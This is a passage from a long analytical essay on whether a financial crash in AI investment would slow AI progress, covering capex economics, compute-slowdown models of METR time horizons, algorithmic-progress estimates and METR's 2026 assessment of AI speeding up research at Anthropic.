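| 30% margin | $638 billion |
| 70% margin | $273 billion |
| 18% cost of capital | $464 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning at a rate of about $118 billion a year in the autumn, less than a third of the first figure. The comparison is too harsh in one way, because the four companies also use their data centres for ordinary cloud computing, search and advertising, and some of Amazon's capex pays for warehouses. But adding the cloud companies' AI revenue to the developers' would overstate the total, because Anthropic pays Amazon and Google for computing and the same customer's dollar would count twice.

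The example also covers only one year's spending. If the four companies spent $725 billion every year, they would eventually have five years' equipment in use and need about $1.9 trillion of revenue a year, or 1 to 2 per cent of world GDP. AI could plausibly earn that much if it did a meaningful share of office work. It earns far less now, so the current spending only makes sense if revenue keeps growing quickly for several more years.

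### How a crash would reach research

A fall in share prices doesn't reduce the cash a company already has, but it means the company must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of new money. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's at its offer price, raising $80 billion means selling about 5 per cent of the company. At $500 billion, it would mean selling 16 per cent, and existing owners might prefer that the company spend less.

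Among the leading developers, OpenAI looks the most exposed. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September but about $750 billion of computing commitments by the end of the decade. Spread over four years, those commitments average nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue. OpenAI recently reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking, though investors still valued it at $1.25 trillion. Even Meta, which long funded its growth from advertising profits, was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). A large fall in Meta's share price could now significantly affect its research budget, which used to depend little on the share price.

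A crash could affect AI progress faster through debt. The main danger is that lenders refuse to renew loans at all, more than that they charge higher interest. In the example, raising the cost of capital from 10 to 18 per cent increases the revenue needed by only about a fifth. But a company like CoreWeave could have full data centres and still fail because it could not refinance. Its suppliers and lenders would then lose money and become more cautious with other companies.

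Bank of America's survey of fund managers from 6 to 12 November showed how far this worry had spread. It covered 169 people who together managed $461 billion. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 38 per cent thought a credit crisis was most likely to begin in the bonds of hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. A record net 38 per cent thought companies were investing too much, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*.

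Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that the share of fund managers who named an AI bubble as the main risk to the world economy rose from 23 per cent in October to 34 per cent. Of the managers, 52 per cent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. This is good evidence of pressure on the companies, but fund managers do not set the companies' budgets, and a cut at one company would not amount to a collapse. The managers still held more technology shares than their benchmarks called for, and only 3 per cent expected a recession.

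A recession would hurt AI developers through their customers. Firms might cancel software they were only trying out, and start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money would have to cut back or close. Some employers would use more AI to save on wages, so demand might not fall everywhere. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year before, so their spending could fall a lot and still be above last year's level. OpenAI's sales stalled without a recession, and the people who spoke to the Journal largely blamed a disappointing model, GPT-6.2.

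Chip orders had held up so far. Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that Dell raised its annual forecasts in November for the third time in the year and its rival HPE raised its revenue outlook, yet both companies' shares fell. If orders fell, part of the effect would take years to appear, because chip and memory makers plan new capacity far ahead. Expansion they cancelled in 2027 would reduce supply later in the decade, even if demand had recovered by then.

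AI researchers often take much of their pay in shares, so they could leave if those shares lost most of their value, although rival employers would probably be short of money as well. Researchers cost much less than their equipment. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September. Even at $1 million each, they would cost $5.3 billion a year, while its spending on computing was running at about $25 billion a year. A company short of cash would therefore save more by cancelling a large training run than by dismissing researchers. It would probably cut experiments and training and protect the chips that serve customers, since those bring in money immediately.

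### What a crash would leave behind

Data centres can be sold and kept running after their owners go bankrupt. Suppose a buyer pays 30 per cent of the original price for the equipment in the example. The running costs stay the same, but the buyer has much less capital to recover, so it breaks even on about $249 billion of revenue a year instead of $383 billion. It could charge about a third less for computing. Trained models would also remain usable, since they are files that any owner with enough chips can run.

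The world's AI computing power would keep growing even if chip sales fell sharply. The total computing power of AI chips sold each year has been growing about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, if one year's sales provide 100 units of computing power, all earlier sales add up to about 67, for a total of 167. If sales then dropped to 50, the total would still rise to 217, an increase of 30 per cent. Without the crash, it would have risen by 150 per cent. Both percentages are slightly too high because they ignore worn-out chips, but the difference between them is the growth in computing power that research would lose in a crash.

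Britain's railway boom followed a similar course. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850, and many shareholders never got their money back. But companies kept opening lines they had already started, which gave the public a national railway network, and the number of passenger journeys roughly doubled over the same five years.

Internet use also kept growing through a crash. The Nasdaq composite lost 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, and several telephone companies that had borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, but the number of internet users grew rapidly, to about a billion by 2005. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 per cent, but its sales rose every year. New owners bought the cable cheaply, which helped make the online services of the next decade affordable.

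These examples suggest that people would keep using AI after a crash, but they are much weaker evidence that progress at the frontier would continue. An existing model would remain useful even if nobody built another, as a railway does. But building better models has so far depended on spending more each time, and new investment collapsed in both busts. British railway construction fell by more than half from its peak in 1847, and American venture capital fell by about four-fifths between 2000 and 2003. A similar fall in AI spending that lasted three years could count as an AI winter even if the number of people using AI doubled.

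Chips also wear out or become outdated much faster than rails and cable. Most of the fibre that companies laid in the 1990s was unused when the bubble burst, but it could still be used years later. A chip that sits idle for four years loses most of its value. But AI companies in 2026 were short of chips, so the chips they bought earned money from the start. The biggest buyers also had large, profitable businesses, unlike most internet start-ups in 2000.

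### Bubble or correction?

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the technology industry, thinks the AI business model does not work. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, whereas every answer from an AI model uses computing power, so the heaviest users cost the most. He argues that developers have hidden this by selling below cost. Many of their customers are start-ups that also lose investors' money and have built products around prices that cannot last. In 2024 he called this a "subprime AI crisis", after the cheap mortgages that American borrowers could not afford once the introductory rates ended. When the subsidies stop, he expects prices to rise, the start-ups to fail and much of the demand to disappear because it existed only at subsidised prices.

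Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence against him. A company that sold its product far below cost could not multiply its revenue and stay close to breaking even on its operations. His argument fits OpenAI better, since it loses far more money than Anthropic on less revenue. He is also right that some of the industry's income is circular. *From record IPO to market surge* (Israel National News, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon among the investors in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares. Several of these companies sell computing or chips to AI developers. But about 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $1 million over the past year, and suppliers' investments cannot explain most of that spending.

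Marcus, the cognitive scientist who doubts that neural networks will become reliable, has a different financial argument. He thinks rival developers use much the same methods and end up with similar models, so they must compete on price and none can earn large profits for long. He also argues that unreliability limits what customers will pay, and that the companies' enormous valuations depend on a breakthrough to AGI, which he does not expect from this technology. He has suggested that OpenAI could become the WeWork of AI, referring to the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed in 2019.

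OpenAI's autumn sales partly support this. They grew strongly after GPT-6 and stalled after one disappointing successor, which suggests that its customers are not very loyal. But if those customers moved to Anthropic, the industry kept their business. Low profits might help AI to spread, although developers would find it harder to pay for larger models. Marcus could therefore be right about shareholders' losses but wrong about how useful AI becomes.

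Dean Baker, an economist who warned of the American housing bubble years before it burst, worries more about the whole economy. He compares share prices with the profits companies could plausibly earn and concludes that investors are counting on profits taking an unrealistic share of national income. While prices are high, shareholders feel richer and spend more, and building data centres adds to demand directly. A crash would reverse both effects. Economists commonly estimate that households cut their spending by 2 to 4 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. At 3 cents, a $10 trillion fall would reduce spending by $300 billion a year, about 1 per cent of American output, not counting any lost construction.

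Baker's argument does not depend on AI failing technically, so it is harder to rebut with benchmark scores or Anthropic's sales. It also describes how a fall in AI shares could hurt customers who had never invested in them. The jobs report of 4 December, which showed that American employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, is consistent with the argument. But high interest rates and fuel prices could have caused that loss on their own.

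Those who see only a correction agree that share prices were high. They think investors had paid too much for companies with a real and growing business, and that the fall brought prices closer to what those businesses could earn. The European Central Bank argued on its blog in August, based on research on past technological revolutions, that share prices were likely to fall, though nobody could predict when. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager whom Moran quotes, thinks investors are moving from buying "compute at any cost" to looking for results. Morgan Stanley called 2027 "the year to embrace risk", and Goldman Sachs expected the main American share index to rise 17 per cent in twelve months.

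Both banks earn fees when companies sell shares and bonds, so their optimism deserves some skepticism. The facts behind it are stronger evidence than their forecasts: cloud demand was growing, equipment makers were raising their own forecasts, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen 47 per cent. These facts make an immediate collapse of AI spending unlikely, but they do not show that revenue will reach the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the spending requires. OpenAI and the companies that rent out chips bought with borrowed money could fail even if the optimists are broadly right about AI.

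### When a market fall would become a winter

The strongest early sign would be most of the large companies cutting their planned capex in dollar terms, not just slowing its growth. A cut at one company would not be enough if others took over its chips and power. The companies' annual results in early 2027 will be the first good chance to check, although signed contracts could keep actual spending rising for a while after plans change.

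A fall in AI developers' combined revenue would be more serious than the stagnation at OpenAI, because it would mean that customers were giving up on AI rather than changing supplier. Idle data centres would mean the same. If CoreWeave went bankrupt and another company quickly put its chips to work, investors would have lost money but the demand for computing would remain. If nobody wanted the chips even at a price that covered little more than electricity, the demand would have gone too.

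To count as an AI winter, a fall in spending would also have to last. If yearly spending peaked at $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to fall to $500 billion or less and stay there until about 2030. Even $500 billion is more than the combined capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2025, so yearly spending during a winter could still be higher than in most years of the boom before it.

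## If computing power grows more slowly, how much do capabilities slow?

If the compute that AI companies use for research and training grew half as fast, the time horizons METR measures would also grow half as fast, according to the most explicit model of the question, in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). That is probably too pessimistic, because some improvements in method would continue anyway.

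### From compute to time horizons

The model has two equations. In the first, a model's time horizon Y depends on its training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, A:

Y = F(A × C)

The product A × C is called effective compute. If better methods let a developer reach the same result with half the compute, A doubles, which helps as much as doubling C.

The second equation describes how methods improve. Researchers test ideas by training models, so progress depends on E, the compute they have for experiments:

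dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. When β is above zero, a fixed amount of experimental compute produces smaller and smaller percentage gains in A. Steady progress therefore requires more and more experiments, and in the long run A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

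Suppose training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, and the horizon rises as effective compute to the power γ. The horizon then grows at the rate

γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving g halves the growth rate of the horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold annual growth.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times more effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. Horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, which would require effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew only about fourfold a year, so they infer that better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of 3.5.

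### A worked example

Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace, and compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. The doubling time would become eight months. Going from 16 hours to a month of work, about 167 hours, requires 3.4 doublings, so it would take about 27 months instead of 13.5.

A milder slowdown in compute growth delays capabilities much less. If compute grows threefold a year, which is closer to what the chip supply now seems to allow, the horizon doubles every five months and reaches a month of work after 17 months.

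The delay also depends on how far away the goal is when the slowdown begins. If compute growth halves only after a year, the horizon has reached 128 hours by then, and it reaches a month of work six weeks late. But it would take 44 months instead of 28 to reach a year of work, about 2,000 hours.

### The projection from OpenAI's plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at the rate of the forecast's final year. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

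The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than it would on the simple trend. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has further to grow when the slowdown begins.

These dates are already outdated, because the projection starts from the old trend of one doubling every seven months. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon in early 2026 at about four hours. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a month of work around the end of 2027. That is before OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow, so the seven-year delay would disappear.

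Slower compute growth would still delay agents that can do month-long tasks in everyday research. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on its employees' real tasks, more than nine doublings short of a month. Even if that horizon doubled every four months, much faster than it has so far, it wouldn't reach a month until late 2029. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028, the horizon wouldn't reach a month until about September 2031.

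### Does capability really follow compute?

To test the first equation, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use nearly the same methods, so the main difference between them is compute. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, each tenfold increase lengthened the horizon by about the same factor. For Qwen, though, they had to estimate horizons from other benchmark scores.

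The gains seemed to shrink slightly for the largest models. If that is real, each further doubling of the horizon needs more compute than the last, so a slowdown in compute growth delays progress much more. With this effect included, the slowdown delays a one-week horizon at 50% reliability by seven years instead of two.

None of this tests the second equation, because comparing models trained with the same methods cannot show whether methods would improve more slowly if researchers had less compute.

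Recent history seems to count against the idea that capabilities slow in strict proportion to computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is roughly half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. But the best score on Epoch's capabilities index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The growth of METR's time horizons also sped up, from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, according to *METR Time Horizons*, whereas the model assumes a constant growth rate.

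World chip sales are a poor measure of what one developer spends on research, and Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Still, the acceleration is hard to attribute to total compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training, with a smaller model.

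The acceleration may have been a one-off, because developers could expand reinforcement learning so quickly only while it used little compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could keep up that pace for only one or two years. Reinforcement learning now takes most of the training compute. From now on, horizons may follow compute more closely and grow more slowly than in 2024–2026.

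### How fast methods improve

If methods kept improving at their old pace after compute growth slowed, capabilities would slow much less than the model predicts. How much less depends partly on how fast methods improve, and estimates of that rate differ enormously.

The most cited estimate is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues. They fitted a scaling law to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, assuming that the same data and model size become more effective by a fixed percentage each year. They found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises. This means it fell by a factor of nearly three each year.

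*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) uses the capabilities index instead of text prediction. Its main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) looked for the model that reached each level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and almost 60-fold in a weighted average. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead author of the two earlier papers, now guesses that the 
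figure for all training is about tenfold a year.

In the last column of the table, compute growth in the worked example slows from fourfold to twofold a year while methods keep improving at the same pace. If methods improved threefold a year, for example, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of twelvefold, and the horizon would double every 5.5 months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Improvement per year (range) | Months from 16 to 167 hours |
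|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text | 3 times (1.5–64) | 19 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's time horizon | 3.5 times (2–37) | 18 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Epoch's index | 6 times (2–50) | 17 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | All training | 10 times (2–50) | 17 |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models | 16–60 times | 16 |
| *Methods slow along with compute* | | *any* | *27* |

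Whether methods slow down along with compute matters far more here than which estimate is right, because it makes the difference between 16–19 months and 27 months.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else that happens after pretraining. Scher measures how quickly a model trained with less compute can match an existing one, which is easier than advancing the frontier because the newer model can learn from the older one's output. In an early example of this technique, called distillation, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Scher's numbers are therefore more useful for predicting how soon others could match today's best capabilities than for predicting how fast the best models would improve if computing power grew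 more slowly.

The data are also thin. Developers rarely disclose training compute, and a few unusual models can determine the result. Scher's estimates for different capability levels range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and one critic said this spread suggests the method is unreliable. Scher replied that most of the estimates were still well above 3. His overall estimate is 20 times a year, with a range of 2 to 200. Ho admits that the statistical model in one of his papers treated all developers as equally efficient at any given time, which Whitfill has argued could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

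*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a more important reason to doubt that methods would keep improving at the same pace. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At the scale of 2023's largest runs, the paper attributes 72 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

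This result fits Davidson's point that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. Much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas would then come from training ever larger models with a few old ideas. Those gains would slow if training runs grew more slowly, however much compute researchers had for experiments. The result supports the link between compute and methods, though for a different reason from the one in the second equation. But Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models and extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude.

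Better training data may explain as much progress as better designs do. Ho thinks data quality better explains the gains in the year before February 2026, when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. Developers can probably keep improving their data even if compute grows more slowly, although generating synthetic data takes compute too.

It is unclear from the evidence how much of the progress in methods depends on compute, but half seems a better guess than all or none. If half does, and methods improve threefold a year, the horizon in the example doubles every 6.5 months and reaches a month of work after about 22 months.

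### AGI by about 2030, or much later

Many people expect AGI either by about 2030 or much later, because compute cannot keep growing several-fold a year. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), sets out this argument in detail and defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.

The compute available for AI is growing about threefold a year, but chip factories and power plants cannot expand that fast for long. The number of researchers is also growing quickly. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, but two more tenfold increases would bring it to 300,000. Each year until about 2030 should therefore bring more progress and a larger chance of reaching AGI than later years will.

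80,000 Hours thinks compute might grow by only 50 per cent a year from 2029. It estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also grew much more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues' model gives about 5.4 years for the same slowdown in compute growth, because it assumes that progress in methods slows as well.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in a debate that the cost of training could slow AI progress. He said the largest training run of 2020 cost $3–5 million, and that the cost had risen about 300-fold in five years. Another such rise would mean a $500 billion training run in 2030, which he thought technology companies could not afford. Unless AI had radically transformed the economy by then, he expected "a bit of an AI winter", or at least a tapering off, after which AGI could take quite a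 long time. He was mainly describing a slowdown rather than a collapse of funding.

Kokotajlo's $500 billion training run is even less affordable than it sounds, because that figure includes only a share of the cost of the chips, which a company also uses for other runs. 80,000 Hours estimates that a $6 billion run needs a cluster costing about $60 billion. At that ratio, Kokotajlo's run would need about $5 trillion of equipment.

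But the limits could rise if AI earned enough. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years, so customers with trillions of dollars of revenue could pay for a much faster expansion. New factories would still take years to build.

AGI could also arrive soon after 2030, so the choice between "by 2030" and "much later" is too stark. As the worked example shows, a slowdown barely delays a goal that is already close. If AI in 2029 were one or two doublings short of AGI, AGI would probably arrive in the early 2030s. 80,000 Hours includes such a case in its rough odds: 40 per cent for transformative AI in the next few years, 30 per cent for a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30 per cent for everything else. It adds that these figures can easily change by 25 percentage points from day to day.

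A slowdown after 2030 would also make AGI less likely in later years, but it is no evidence that AGI will come before then. The chance of AGI by 2030 depends on how far away it is now. If Sutskever or LeCun is right that current models lack something essential, the date may depend more on when somebody has the right idea than on compute growth. Even if compute were growing slowly in the 2030s, researchers would have far more of it for testing ideas than they have today, so the yearly chance of a breakthrough might not fall much.

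### What the model leaves out

Whitfill and colleagues treat the growth of compute as given, but better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. They also leave out the compute that models use while answering. Even if compute grew more slowly, a company could extend its models' time horizons by letting them work longer on each task.

Developers could also devote a larger share of their research compute to final training runs. In 2024, only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to these runs, and the rest went to experiments and other work that didn't end up in a released model (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Raising that share to half would make the final run five times larger, equivalent to a little over a year of fourfold annual growth. But OpenAI could do this only once, and it would nearly halve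 the compute for experiments.

The main equations also omit human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them and let their number keep growing, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The size of this difference depends on how well extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this from the companies' past spending was inconclusive. They suggest measuring it by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive.

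The largest omission from Whitfill and colleagues' model is AI that does research. They assume that only experimental compute limits the development of better methods, which rules out a runaway improvement in software alone. In Gan's model, by contrast, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, and more capable AI makes the same compute more productive. If compute stopped growing, progress would gradually fade in Whitfill and colleagues' model but continue and even speed up in Gan's.

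## Could AI that does AI research keep progress going?

AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, and this could partly offset a slowdown in compute growth. But nobody has shown that the effect can sustain itself. When AI speeds up AI research, it yields better AI, which speeds up research further. People in the field usually call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement.

### A loop that feeds itself

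The standard model of the loop resembles the equation for better methods in Whitfill and colleagues' model. If A is the efficiency of the training methods and R is the research effort, A grows at the rate

k × R^λ / A^β

Here k is a constant, λ again measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas. Usually λ is below one, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

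Now suppose AI does all the research. Methods that are twice as efficient might let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R would rise in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A comes sooner than the last if λ is greater than β, and later if λ is smaller. If the two are equal, A doubles at regular intervals.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years in total. This is the mathematical version of an "intelligence explosion", though something would obviously stop it in practice. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.6, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, so if the first takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half.

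A company's progress can also speed up while it is still far from the threshold. Suppose AI tools double the research effort once and then stop improving. With λ at 0.6, progress immediately speeds up by about 50 per cent, but it slows again as ideas get harder to find. A year of faster progress is therefore weak evidence of a runaway loop.

### Experiments still need chips

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a company can't multiply those as easily. To allow for this, the model can split research effort into labour L and experimental compute E:

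R = L^α × E^(1−α)

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters. If AI labour grows in proportion to A while experimental compute stays fixed, A's growth rate is proportional to A^(αλ−β), so the loop speeds up only if αλ is greater than β. If labour and experiments matter equally, α is 0.5 and λ must be more than twice β, so the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 no longer speeds up.

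A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. The loop's strength is s = αλ/β, and it sustains itself once s reaches 1. If s is below 1 and experimental compute grows steadily, AI labour eventually makes methods improve 1/(1−s) times as fast as they would with a fixed workforce.

| Strength of the loop (s) | How fast methods improve, compared with a fixed workforce |
|---|---|
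| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 1 or more | no steady rate, progress keeps speeding up |

Below the threshold, though, the faster rate still depends on how fast experimental compute grows. If that growth halves, methods eventually improve half as fast. Such a loop can offset a compute slowdown only if it gets stronger while compute growth is slowing.

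The model also assumes that labour can always replace some experiments. If it can't, extra AI researchers would be nearly useless without more chips. According to METR's *Notes*, Cunningham and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026) models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

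The best evidence on the loop in practice is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

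The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Three of these models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic also turned down a small number of METR's requests for data.

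Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that when METR changed its assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The public evidence alone is therefore compatible with almost no acceleration.

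METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thinks other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

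In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). For example, writing code faster does not shorten the wait for a training run to finish.

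AI was mostly assisting people. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press report.

METR also looked for anything that would stop progress within 12 months, including shortages of data, training compute and experimental compute, and found no significant bottleneck. But it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary.

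Readers cannot check most of this. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that might speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would show others how to achieve it.

His reason is plausible, and METR controlled its own conclusions. Still, METR's claim that progress has sped up deserves more trust than its claim that the pace has doubled. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with clear answers, and METR reported in a March note that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in one well-known benchmark.

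### Why the public index looks steadier

Epoch's index for the whole frontier hardly shows this acceleration. It has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024. If every leading developer had sped up as much as Anthropic did on AECI, the index would be rising about 27 points a year, but it rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the difference comes from unreleased models, which Epoch's index doesn't include. Another part probably comes from Anthropic having started behind the frontier. A company that is behind can improve faster than the frontier, and this need not change the frontier's growth rate until the company takes the lead. METR warned that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 might have been unusually slow.

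Something similar happened with revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, total growth rose towards Anthropic's rate without either company speeding up. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its old rate once it earns most of the industry's revenue, and the same question applies to its models now that they are at the frontier.

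When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which would mean about 20 points a year on Epoch's scale. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first would mean that the acceleration at Anthropic is smaller than it looks, while the second could make Anthropic's own trend the better guide.

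Anthropic's published estimates had been lower than METR's. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the report and called a higher figure plausible. METR used one of the indicators in that version to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reported.

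In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report on the model, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. All of these figures are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic could deny the doubling that METR reported without disagreeing much about the evidence.

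The difference still matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide when its models need stronger safeguards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions.

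It is harder to tell whether the faster pace will last. Results from the newest models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, but they cover only a few months. AI progress also sped up earlier without AI doing the research, when the first reasoning models arrived, though one of the four measures Epoch AI used showed no acceleration then.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic tracks the loop more directly by estimating how much of its own AI research Claude leads. In September, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that this share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. People still supervise the work Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their ratings could distort the trend.

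When AI takes over part of the work, the remaining work limits the speed-up. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 26 per cent less time, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast in this way, AI would have to take over at least 90 per cent of the work. But Claude also helps people with the work it does not lead, so the total speed-up could be greater than 1.35 times.

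The share could also rise without AI replacing anyone. If Claude runs hundreds of small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, it leads more of the research, even if few of those experiments are useful. A better index would weight each piece of work by how much it improved the next model, though researchers would find that very hard to judge.

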